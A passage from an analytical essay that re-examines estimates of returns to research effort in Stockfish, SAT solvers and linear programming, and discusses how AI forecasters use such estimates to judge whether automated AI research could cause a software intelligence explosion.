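The errors on the US exponents are so large because productivity and research input both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, and steady growth determines only the ratio λ/β. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations for separating the exponents by 1 − ρ², so the 67 years of US data are equivalent to only about three independent observations.

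The ratio r is easier to estimate, but only if one assumes that research has some effect. In six of the 100 bootstrap runs, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Without these runs, the median r is 0.251, with a standard error of 0.056. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the US data give only weak evidence that this measure of research input affects productivity at all.

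In chess, the number of tests and the engine's efficiency moved together much less closely. The irregular growth makes the naive estimate misleading for Stockfish, but it also allows the full model to separate λ from β.

### How the Elo conversion changes r

Suppose that a doubling of computation is worth e Elo points, so that A = 2^(D/e). If e falls from 99 to 70, the same rating gain contains 99/70, or 1.42, times as many doublings. Every efficiency factor A becomes A^1.42. The model fits exactly as well as before if one divides β by 1.42 and leaves λ alone, so r rises by a factor of 1.42. In general,

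r ≈ 82 / e

At 70 points per doubling, the same ratings and test counts give an r of about 1.17, above the threshold. The next table applies this formula to several measurements. Only 0.825 is a published estimate, and the other values are recalculated from it.

| Basis for the conversion | Elo points per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small speedups in 10-second games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Small speedups in 60-second games, as in the study | 99 | 0.825 |
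| Eight times as much time in 60-second games | 73 | 1.13 |
| Figure often quoted by chess programmers | 70 | 1.17 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to match version 17 in 60-second games | 41 | 2.0 |

Any value below about 82 points per doubling puts r above 1. The standard error grows in proportion to r. At 70 points, r is 1.17 with a standard error of 0.21, so the estimate is less than one standard error above 1. Epoch AI described the original result as weak evidence against runaway progress in AI, if AI research resembles work on chess engines. At 70 points, the same data would be weak evidence for it.

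The ratings and test counts cannot show which conversion is right, because the model predicts the same Elo gains with all of them. Choosing between them requires separate experiments on the value of extra computation, and the results of those experiments depend on the length of the games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* reports a 2016 test in which the engine Komodo 9.3 gained 144 points when its time doubled from 10 to 20 seconds, but only 51 when it doubled from 1,280 to 2,560 seconds. For gains in that range, the formula would give values of r from 0.57 to 1.6.

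The three speedup tests behind the study's conversion each have an error margin of about 2.6 points, which makes the constant uncertain by about 10 percent. They probably also overstate the value of a full doubling. In games of the same length, giving Stockfish eight times as much time gained it 218 points, an average of 73 per doubling, with each doubling helping less than the one before.

### A conversion that changes over time

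Erdil and colleagues used one conversion from Elo points to efficiency for the whole decade, but extra time became less valuable as Stockfish improved. In games of 5 seconds per side, Stockfish's developers found that a 20 percent difference in time was worth 38 Elo points to version 7, 41 to version 11 and only 25 to version 15. Each Elo point in the later years therefore represents a larger gain in efficiency than the single conversion implies.

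Direct matches show how large the error can be. The formula converts version 17's lead over version 14 in fast games into an efficiency factor of 3.2, but the measured factor was about 6. In the longer games with more balanced openings, the lead was only 72 points, which the formula converts into a factor of 1.65, but version 14 lost narrowly even with eight times as much time.

For the earlier years, the formula may instead overstate efficiency gains. At the study's average growth rate of 55 percent, efficiency would have risen more than 70-fold between versions 3 and 13. In a match of short games between those versions, hippke measured only a 32-fold increase.

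If the formula overstates early gains and understates later ones, efficiency growth slowed less than the study's series shows, so the fitted β is too high and r too low. The size of this error is uncertain because the matches used different game lengths and openings. Direct matches between many pairs of versions, with the time adjusted until each match was even, would give a better estimate than the formula.

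### The jump in 2020

Erdil and colleagues deliberately split the data so that the NNUE jump fell in the first 80 percent, which they used to fit the models. Otherwise, both models would have been fitted to a period without large jumps, and their estimated noise would have been almost normally distributed. The comparison would then have depended mostly on which model happened to give slightly more probability to an extreme event. The choice is reasonable, but they picked the split after seeing the data, which makes the test somewhat less independent.

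One jump is also too little evidence to estimate how often jumps occur. Jumps as large as the one in 2020 are uncommon in simulations of the fitted model, even with heavy-tailed randomness.

The model treats the jump as a lucky result of Stockfish's own research, although the main idea came from shogi programmers. Counting their work would raise research input before 2020, but nobody knows by how much.

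In the model, improvements also become harder to find after a jump, just as they do after a series of small gains. With β = 0.476, a sudden 92 percent gain in efficiency should reduce the growth rate by 27 percent if the number of tests stays the same. Stockfish instead gained Elo points faster in the months after version 12 than in the three years before NNUE. More testing may explain some of this, but the network probably also created new ways to improve the engine, such as better training data and larger networks. A single β for the whole decade does not account for this.

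### Whether more tests caused the progress

Even a perfect statistical fit would not prove that tests speed up progress, because the number of tests may itself depend on how easy progress is, a problem economists call endogeneity. Developers and volunteers may contribute more when the engine is improving quickly, as they may have done after NNUE arrived. The estimate of λ would then be too high, because some of the progress was already under way before the extra tests. If developers instead run more tests because good ideas have become scarce, tests will rise while progress slows, and the estimate will be too low.

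The usual remedy is an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. For Fishtest, this might be a large donation of computer time that a company made for reasons unrelated to Stockfish's progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none that was convincing and had enough data. They say this problem could overturn their finding that the number of tests matters.

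A second difficulty is that each test requires both a programmer's idea and donated computing. If the number of useful tests depends equally on both, doubling the programmers alone would raise that number by a factor of 1.41. Efficiency would eventually rise by a factor of only 1.33, so r for labour alone would be about 0.41. If doubling the programmers would double the number of useful tests without more computers, r for labour would be the full 0.825. The test counts are consistent with both cases.

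Computing may also have grown faster than the number of tests, since smaller improvements take more games to detect. If computing grew twice as fast throughout, using it as the input instead of the number of tests would halve both λ and r.

### Use of the estimate since 2024

Later work has mostly reused or criticised the estimate instead of redoing it with better data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites Erdil and colleagues for returns of about 1.25 across several kinds of software, including chess. The estimate for chess alone is a third lower, which takes it below the threshold.

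*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the Jones law is likely to mislead forecasters who apply it far outside the conditions where it has been observed. The number of daily tests on Fishtest grew about tenfold over a decade, so the chess data provide little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in research effort. The essay also points out that a shortage of computing power can limit what additional researchers achieve.

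Stockfish's later releases allow a rough check on the fitted exponents. Assuming tests kept growing by 23 percent a year, the smoothed version of the record above predicts gains of about 42 Elo points a year in 2023, falling to 37 by 2026. Versions 17 and 18 came close to this, gaining 39 and 33 points a year, but version 19 gained 74 points a year, twice the predicted rate. The change of openings in 2023 makes the later gains look larger on the older scale. Without the test counts for 2026, we cannot tell whether the faster progress was a burst or the result of more effort.

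## Estimated returns for SAT and linear programming

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for SAT solvers and linear programming, but they had only one average growth rate for each field, far less data than they had for Stockfish. Their central estimates are 3.54 for SAT and 1.08 for linear programming. The SAT value is the highest in their study, and it depends on a doubling time that nobody measured.

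### One growth rate for each field

They measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers on each subject, as labeled in OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly work. The subject labels were "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming".

The estimates use an efficiency doubling time of 2 years for SAT from 1997 to 2018 and 6.3 years for LP from 1998 to 2018. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors gives naive estimates of the returns to research effort of 4.17 for SAT and 1.51 for LP. These values imply that the number of authors grew by about 8.3 percent a year in SAT and 7.3 percent in LP.

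The dates for LP are slightly off. The doubling time comes from the ninefold gain that Koch and colleagues measured between codes from 2000 to 2003 and codes from 2017 to 2020. If the typical gap was 18 years instead of 20, the naive estimate rises from 1.5 to about 1.7.

### How a single number can narrow the estimate

The Jones law has three unknown constants, and a version with random variation has a fourth. One growth rate cannot determine all four, because many combinations fit it perfectly. Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before one looks at the data. It then gives more weight to the values that make the observed data likely. The result is the posterior.

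Their prior for both β and λ was a half-Cauchy distribution, which has the density

p(x) = 2 / (π(1 + x²)) for x > 0

Half of the prior's probability lies below 1, but it has a very long tail, and the middle 90 percent runs from 0.08 to 12.7. Since r is the ratio of λ to β, its prior is wider still, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.027 to 37.5. The researchers wanted wide priors because what people know about how fast these fields have moved comes from the same data, so building that knowledge into the priors would count the evidence twice.

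The model itself is the Jones law with random shocks:

dA/A = θ·A^(−β)·I^λ dt + σ·A^(−β/2)·I^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the ordinary law. In the second, dW is normally distributed noise and σ sets its size. The exponents are half as large as in the first term, so the variance of the noise rises in proportion to expected progress. Unlike the Stockfish model, this one has no sudden jumps. It also gives the exact probability of any change in efficiency over any length of time, whereas the Stockfish model relied on an approximation that works over two weeks but not over twenty years.

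A rough calculation shows why one data point narrows the estimate of r so much. The number of LP authors grew about 4.3-fold in twenty years. Under steady growth, efficiency would have risen by a factor of 4.3^r, which is a 16 percent gain at r = 0.1 and a factor of about two million at r = 10. The measured factor was 9, which corresponds to r = 1.5. Values far from 1.5 can still fit if the field started well away from steady growth or had extraordinary luck, but they lose most of their probability.

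The example also shows how much the method has in common with the naive estimate. Erdil and colleagues centred the prior for the initial growth rate of efficiency on r times the growth rate of the number of authors, so steady growth is the typical outcome under this prior. They warn that this choice has a large effect. With only one data point, a low r tends to account for part of any slow progress in the model's fit.

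### The estimates

The table gives the posterior medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | SAT solvers | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.65 (0.14 to 2.89) | 1.29 (0.25 to 4.95) |
| λ | 2.14 (0.39 to 11.3) | 1.26 (0.22 to 5.77) |
| r | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| Naive r | 4.17 | 1.51 |

The intervals for r are far narrower than the prior, but those for λ are too wide to rule out much. The median λ for SAT, 2.14, is also hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 4.4 times as fast, even though researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The fitted λ for Stockfish was only 0.39. Fitting the model to very fast progress and modest growth in the number of authors pushes the estimate of λ up and that of β down, so the high λ may result from an exaggerated rate of progress.

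Epoch AI says in its summary of the paper that none of these estimates is significantly above 1. This is right for LP, where the chance that r exceeds 1 is only slightly more than half under the model. It doesn't match the SAT result, whose 90 percent interval lies entirely above 1, leaving a chance of less than 5 percent under the model that r is below 1.

The summary's caution is still justified, because the interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. The model treats the two-year doubling time as exact. It also assumes that the Jones law holds and that the number of authors is the right measure of effort, and a single data point is not enough to test either assumption.

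### Where the two-year doubling came from

Erdil and colleagues derived the SAT doubling time from two statements. The first is the conclusion of the time-leap experiment by Fichte and colleagues, that algorithms had "at least as much impact" as hardware. The second is Moore's law, taken to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. If software kept up with hardware, its efficiency must also have doubled every two years, which would have made SAT solvers about 1,450 times as efficient in 2018 as in 1997.

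The experiment's estimate of solver progress depends on the two computers it used. Old solvers on the 2019 machine solved about as many formulas as new solvers on the 1999 machine, so replacing the solver helped about as much as replacing the computer. The gain in solver efficiency should therefore be close to the speedup between the two machines. Moore's law would put this speedup at a factor of about 1,000, but it originally described the number of components on a chip. Manufacturers used many of the extra components to add processor cores, and the solvers in the experiment ran on only one core.

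The best available substitute is the 20-fold hardware speedup that Koch and colleagues measured for linear programming. Over 20 years, that is a growth rate of 15 percent a year. Dividing by the 8.3 percent growth in authors gives

r ≈ 15 / 8.3 ≈ 1.8

This recalculation, which is not a published estimate, lowers the naive value for SAT from 4.2 to less than half that. Because the new value is so close to the naive value for LP, the Bayesian interval for SAT would probably also include 1.

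The factor of 20 could be wrong for SAT because the machines and problems differ from those in the LP tests. The new processor's clock rate was 5.6 times the old one's in the SAT experiment and four to five times in the LP tests, which suggests a similar or slightly larger speedup for SAT. But SAT solvers depend heavily on fast memory, and the speedup in the LP tests ranged from 7 on a busy machine to 47 on the most favourable problem. Over 20 years, those extremes would give naive values of 1.2 and 2.3, both far below 4.2.

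The choice of dates matters about as much. A 20-fold gain over the 13 years between Forklift and Glucose, the solvers that tied, would give a naive value of 2.8.

Biere and colleagues objected to the 2020 version of the experiment because some old solvers gave wrong answers. Accounting for this would raise the estimate of software progress, but it does not justify the two-year doubling. In the 2021 version, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers, and the two teams still performed about equally well.

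### What measured solving times imply

Grace measured SAT progress directly, from the fastest solving times in three competitions. The next table lists naive values of r calculated from these and other measurements. Every value is based on 8.3 percent annual growth in the number of authors, which is the average for 1997 to 2018 and may be wrong for any shorter period. Only the first value is a published estimate.

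| Basis | Growth of efficiency per year | Naive r |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as in the study | 35% | 4.2 |
| 20-fold gain in 20 years | 15% | 1.8 |
| 20-fold gain from 2003 to 2016 | 23% | 2.8 |
| Competition times, 2007–2009 | 14% | 1.7 |
| Competition times, 2009–2011 | 45% | 5.4 |
| Competition times, both periods combined | 22% | 2.6 |
| Winners of 2019 and 2022 on formulas from 2002 | 7% | 0.9 |

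The estimate can take almost any value from 0.9 to 5.4, depending on the period chosen. The lowest value is the least reliable because it comes from two solvers and 80 old formulas.

A fixed exponent cannot explain why the growth rate tripled between 2007–2009 and 2009–2011. Under the Jones law with λ = 1, an 8.3 percent yearly rise in authors increases the growth rate by at most 18 percent over two years, and by that much only if improvements are not getting harder to find. Even the implausible λ of 2.14 would allow an increase of only 43 percent. Either SAT solving had a small burst around 2010, or the measurements are too noisy to give a useful r for such short periods. Noise is at least as likely as a burst, because the 2011 measurements used different formulas and newer computers.

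The naive r also depends on how hard the formulas are. Over the two periods combined, it is 1.1 for formulas that had taken less than a second to solve and 3.3 for those that had taken more than 100 seconds.

Grace also examined randomly generated formulas. The organisers create new ones for each competition, so developers cannot tune their solvers on them in advance. About half of these formulas have a solution, and the two halves take very different amounts of time to process. For each of 25 types, Grace therefore recorded the times for the formulas at the 25th and 75th percentiles of difficulty rather than the median. Times fell by 12 percent a year for the easier formulas and 29 percent for the harder ones, which gives naive values of 1.5 and 4.1.

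Most of these values are above 1, but the naive method can overstate r badly. For Stockfish, it gave almost three times the fitted value. If it overstated the SAT figure of 1.8 by the same factor, the corrected figure would be about 0.6.

### One exponent for two periods of linear programming

LP's longer record allows a rough check on whether a single exponent can describe both fast and slow progress. According to Bixby's tests of CPLEX, software made LP about 1,000 times faster between 1987 and 2001. The gain from 2001 to 2020 was only ninefold. If the number of authors grew by 7 percent a year throughout, the naive r falls from 7.0 in the earlier period to 1.7 in the later one. This drop may reflect exhaustion, but the Jones law also predicts a slowdown when a field starts with unusually fast growth.

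The exact solution of the law, in which A^β rises in proportion to accumulated research, shows whether one exponent can cover both periods. Set efficiency to 1 in 1987, so that it reaches 1,000 in 2001 and 9,000 in 2020. Dividing the equation for 1987–2020 by the one for 1987–2001 removes the unknown constant θ:

(9000^β − 1) / (1000^β − 1) = (e^(0.07·33·λ) − 1) / (e^(0.07·14·λ) − 1)

The right side is the research accumulated by 2020 divided by the research accumulated by 2001. At λ = 1, it equals 5.45, so β must be 0.77 and r is 1/0.77, or 1.3. At λ = 0.4, close to the value for Stockfish, it equals 3.17, so β must be 0.52 and r is 0.78.

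These values of r are also recalculations, and they depend on an assumed growth rate for the number of authors before 1998. At λ = 1, r would be about 1.6 if the number of authors grew by 5 percent a year and 1.0 if it grew by 10 percent.

So one exponent can fit both the 1,000-fold gain and the ninefold one. The fit is not evidence for the law, because there are three unknown constants and only two gains. Any λ from 0.4 to 1 has a matching β that reproduces both gains exactly. The value of r passes 1 when λ is about 0.6, and we cannot tell from the speed record whether λ is above or below that. Economists often assume λ = 1 for convenience, but Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which would favour lower values of λ.

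The method of calculation can change the estimate of r as much as the choice of λ. Bloom and colleagues used a shortcut that divides the decline in research productivity between two periods by the growth in efficiency between the starts of those periods. Applied to these LP figures, the shortcut gives an r of 2.6 at λ = 1 and 1.4 at λ = 0.4, about twice the exact values. Erdil and colleagues show that it fails because it treats efficiency as roughly constant within each period. In LP, efficiency rose 1,000-fold within a single period. The shortcut is accurate when the periods are short and far apart. For US productivity, where Bloom and colleagues compared decades across most of a century, the error is only a few percent.

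### The timing of the slowdown

Measurements from shorter periods offer a partial test of the two fits. The table compares what each predicts with the CPLEX record.

| Period | Predicted gain, λ = 1 | Predicted gain, λ = 0.4 | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1992 | 170 | 118 | not available |
| 1997–2001 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 on average, over 20 for the largest models |
| 2001–2004 | 1.5 | 1.6 | about 3 |
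| 2004–2020 | 6.0 | 5.7 | about 3 |

Both fits put most of the progress in the first five years, which is possible if CPLEX was still catching up with older codes. The fits also come close to the average gain for 1997 to 2001, but not to the much larger gain on the biggest models.

The fits are worse after 2001. Under the Jones law, growth slows gradually, while Bixby's figures suggest that rapid progress continued until 2004 and that the standard algorithms then almost stopped improving. A break that sharp would be evidence against a stable exponent, even though the averages for the two long periods are compatible with one. But the factor of 3 for 2001 to 2004 is rough, and an error in it would change the gain for 2004 to 2020 in the opposite direction. Running the CPLEX versions from 1988 to 2020 on one set of problems would show when the slowdown began. Estimating r would also require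 a count of the people who worked on LP codes in those years.

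## What forecasters of AI progress infer

Forecasters have used these estimates, despite their gaps, to judge whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up their own progress. Many call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of computers. Since 2025, most forecasts have started from data on AI itself and used chess, SAT and linear programming only as a check, if at all.

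### The values forecasters adopt

Alongside chess, SAT and LP, Epoch AI estimated returns for image recognition and for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The median estimate was above 1 in every field except chess, but Epoch's researchers trusted the chess estimate most because its data were better. They concluded that returns above 1 were plausible for software but that the evidence was inconclusive. They were more confident about a scenario in which the stock of computers also grows. Research input can then rise faster than efficiency, so progress may accelerate even if r is below 1.

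Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made a stronger case for acceleration on fixed hardware in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They listed Epoch's estimates for all five fields but considered image recognition, with an r of 1.4, the most relevant to modern AI. They raised that estimate for two reasons, each of which they thought might double r. First, better training and better ways of using a trained system multiply each other's benefits. Second, AI systems become more capable as well as cheaper to run, and a measure of efficiency doesn't count the added capability. Their best guess was between 1 and 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of computers.

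Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the argument into a series of numerical steps.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
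| Researchers can no longer exploit ever larger computers | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the final value of r, and about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate. The upward steps multiply r by almost 3 and the downward steps divide it by more than 3, so a moderate error in any one step could move the result across the threshold of 1. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

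None of these steps uses data from chess, SAT or LP, but using it would change the answer. Applying the same proportional changes to the central estimates for these older fields gives about 0.7 for chess, 0.9 for LP and 3.0 for SAT. These figures are recalculations, and some of the steps make little sense for a solver, but they show that the choice of field still matters after the adjustments.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill doubt that the available data can support any such number. In their 2025 essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they estimated returns for language models partly from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 130 percent a year and its staff at 85 percent, while the efficiency of language models grew at about 110 percent. Ho and Whitfill assumed that 1 percent more computing raises research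 input by 0.67 percent and that 1 percent more staff raises it by 0.33 percent. Input therefore grew by about 115 percent a year (0.67 × 130 + 0.33 × 85), and

r ≈ 110 / 115 ≈ 0.96

If the stock of computers is fixed, only the labour part of research input can grow, which cuts r to a third of this estimate, about 0.3. The same correction also puts all their other estimates for AI software below 1. But they do not treat this as a forecast, because the inputs are so doubtful. A count of one company's staff leaves out ideas from universities, and a count of papers on language leaves out ideas from image recognition, such as the residual connections that language models now use.

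In the discussion of his proposed chess experiment, Paul Christiano argued that returns to research effort in other fields are evidence about neural networks, even though the techniques differ. If doubling research effort doubled performance in several unrelated fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks. If such returns were rare, he would doubt that neural networks could sustain them, even after seeing them hold over the first few orders of magnitude. Forecasters can therefore use older fields such as chess engines and solvers to study what happens after decades of work, which they cannot yet observe in AI.

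### Whether fields with long records are typical

One commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is a biased choice because a field with a long, consistent record probably never had a single huge breakthrough. Such records would show steady progress even if most algorithms improve in leaps or not at all. Chess ratings show no such breakthrough. AI Impacts found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and the 93 points from NNUE in 2020 amount to less than two years of the average gain on the Swedish rating list.

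Christiano replied that he knew of very few enormous breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about. He thinks researchers usually find the big ideas before a problem matters, so a forecaster who looks only at important problems would rarely see such a breakthrough.

Sherry and Thompson studied a much wider sample, using more than 1,100 research papers to trace the history of algorithms for 113 problems described as important in textbooks. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than in earlier algorithms. The results depend heavily on problem size.

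| Number of items in the problem | Median improvement per year | Problems where algorithms improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement varied widely around the medians. For nearly half of the problems, algorithms improved little or not at all, even at large problem sizes, while for 14 percent they improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The average problem had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. One problem with few improvements is constructing optimal binary search trees, which arrange data so that a program can find common items quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a far faster one, and Hu and Tucker improved on it in the same year, but fifty years later nobody had found an exact method that scales better.

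Steady progress is therefore unusual for a single algorithm. The Jones law describes a flow of many improvements, so it can hardly apply to a problem that has had only one or two. AI software may still progress smoothly because, like a chess engine, it combines many algorithms, and irregular gains tend to even out when there are enough of them.

The survey is also an imperfect base rate for programs that people use. Sherry and Thompson left chess out of their survey because nobody can verify that a chess move is optimal. CDCL made SAT solvers much faster on practical formulas without improving the worst-case guarantee, so their method would not count it as an improvement. Some of the problems that showed no improvement already had an optimal algorithm, and others may have attracted little research. In either case, r cannot be inferred from the low growth rate.

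Eth and Davidson used the survey to make a rough estimate of r. They divided the median improvement for the largest problems, 28 percent a year, by a 7 percent growth rate for research effort, which gives an r of 4. The same method gives 2.1 for problems with a million items and 0.9 for those with a thousand. One reason to prefer the highest figure is that AI systems learn from very large datasets. But the 7 percent comes from the growth of programming jobs and computing degrees in the United States, and most of those people never try to invent a better algorithm. Eth and Davidson warn against putting much weight on this estimate.

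The survey also contains some evidence of exhaustion. In the 1970s, researchers improved the algorithms for 34 percent of the known problems, and they did so for a smaller share in each later decade. Sherry and Thompson cannot tell whether good ideas became scarce, the algorithms reached their mathematical limits, or researchers moved on to approximate methods.

The selection objection is a good reason not to treat any value from chess, SAT or LP as typical of algorithms. It does not show whether those values are too high or too low for AI, because the survey's fast-improving and stagnant problems would shift the estimate in opposite directions.

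### Efficiency and research ability

In the forecasters' model, a gain in AI software must increase the amount of research that AI systems do. Gains in Stockfish don't have this effect, because a more efficient Stockfish plays equally well with less computing but cannot write the next version.

The chess, SAT and LP records fit this model better than the AI data in one respect, because they measure how much computation a program needs to run. For AI systems doing research, that amount would determine how many could run on a given stock of computers. Epoch's image recognition data measure the computation needed to train a system, and its reinforcement learning data measure how much experience a system needs to learn. Epoch's researchers acknowledge that neither measure exactly matches the model.

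Davidson and Houlden tried to account for gains in ability by converting them into numbers of AI copies. If an improvement speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies would, they count it as one doubling of software. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency is worth about 1.7 such doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They settled on 2. Without this conversion, their final value of r would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2.

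Ho and Whitfill think the value of extra intelligence is too poorly understood for a conversion like this. Even an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute little to research. Making AI researchers smarter may therefore help much more than adding more of them, which would raise r. But intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would probably lower r.

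Chess engines have only a weak version of the feedback loop, in which a better engine scores the positions used to train the next neural network. People still wrote the code and chose what to test, so we cannot infer from the record what would happen if the program took over that work.

Another difference is that Stockfish's developers can test a small code change as soon as they have written it, whereas a new AI system may need months of training. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could train a system in a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computation. Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they regard the question as open.

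### Gains that depend on faster hardware

Epoch's researchers were cautious mainly because software and hardware have improved at similar rates. Faster computers may let people try more complex ideas, in which case software progress would slow if the stock of computers stopped growing. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in the five fields they studied, which included chess and Go. As with chess, these percentages may include some gains that came from software.

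Part of the link may come from the size of the problems people solve. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the most similar item in a collection, Sherry and Thompson calculated that the same series of improvements was worth a factor of 15 with 100 items and about 4 million with 100 million. If people move to larger problems as their computers improve, measured software progress rises even when nobody invents anything.

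The same effect may explain much of the progress in language models, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay. The essay draws on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who compared a modern transformer with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation to reach the same result in training runs of 10^15 calculations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations, close to the largest runs in the data, gives a factor of more than 20,000. Most of this gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from applying more computation to a few older ideas.

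That extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test improvements in training data. The essay's author thinks better data explains a large share of progress, and it is unclear whether those gains also depend on how much computing power is used.

The essay also estimates that software progress is faster than earlier estimates of r for language models assumed. Those estimates assumed that software cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, but the author's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a factor of 10 would raise r from 0.96 to about 2.0, or give an r of about 0.7 if the stock of computers is fixed. The author gives no precise figure but considers an explosion less likely than before, because no existing model of r accounts for gains that come from larger training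 runs.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why AI researchers might manage without more computers. Each gain in efficiency reduces the computation an experiment needs, so the same machines can run more experiments. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. With plenty of AI labour, researchers could design each experiment more carefully and stop it as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better instructions and tools for existing systems.

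The dispute is largely about the size of one correction. Davidson and Houlden lowered r by a quarter because computing for experiments would stop growing, while Ho and Whitfill lowered it by two thirds. With the larger cut, Davidson and Houlden's final value would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. They chose the smaller cut because the most important experiments use about as much computing as training a leading AI system. Those systems have grown along with the supply of computing, so researchers have never been able to run many experiments of that size, yet progress has been fast.

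Ho and Whitfill propose measuring the effect directly, either by giving researchers different computing budgets at random and comparing how much they discover, or by checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Fishtest's maintainers could run a smaller version of the first experiment by limiting the number of test games in randomly chosen months. The results would show how much Stockfish's progress depends on computing and how much on programmers' ideas. But the test would not reproduce the scale of modern AI training, and Ho and Whitfill warn that few organisations have enough computing to do that.

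### Research effort hundreds of times larger

Davidson and Houlden imagine that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold almost at once. In the records for chess, SAT and LP, research input grew at most about tenfold.

If Stockfish's λ of 0.392 held over such a range, 900 times the effort would make progress about 14 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's economic model gives a factor of 15, the product of 2.8 from the extra copies and 5.5 from faster thinking. The two results agree by chance, since neither rests on an observation of a 900-fold increase. Davidson and Houlden also used interviews with five AI researchers, whose estimates imply a speed-up of about 10. When the interviewers asked about each source separately, the answers implied 28. The final model uses a range from 2 to 32, with a median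 of 8.

Ho and Whitfill object that the Jones law sets no limit on how much work people can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The value of λ measured over a tenfold increase may therefore be much too high for a 900-fold one. Even the AI agents that rewrote SAT solvers provide no test of this, because they did roughly the same amount of work in each cycle.

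A large initial speed-up would matter even if r were below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which the first doubling of AI software takes one month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. With the central estimate for Stockfish, 0.825, software improves 128-fold in a little over eleven months. At an r of 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the one before, and the modelled level of software becomes infinite within three months. Whether r is above 1 therefore affects how long rapid progress lasts more than whether it happens.

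Davidson and Houlden avoid the infinity by assuming that r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at a physical limit. They place this limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Their simulations give a probability of about 60 percent that AI makes more than three years of progress (at recent rates) within one year, and about 20 percent that it makes more than ten. They describe the distance to the limit as especially uncertain, and no record from chess, SAT or LP can help to estimate it.

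### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now relies mostly on measurements of AI at work. Its original model used the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added as alternatives how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue those companies earn.

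In November the group sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this by November at less than 4 percent.

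The update's unanimous forecast is now that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The table gives the dates from several of its methods.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Trend in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
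| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

These methods extrapolate from AI companies, not from chess, SAT or LP. The update also uses a simple model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can accelerate by itself. Estimates of r are supposed to determine whether it can, but the model's prediction assumes that it can.

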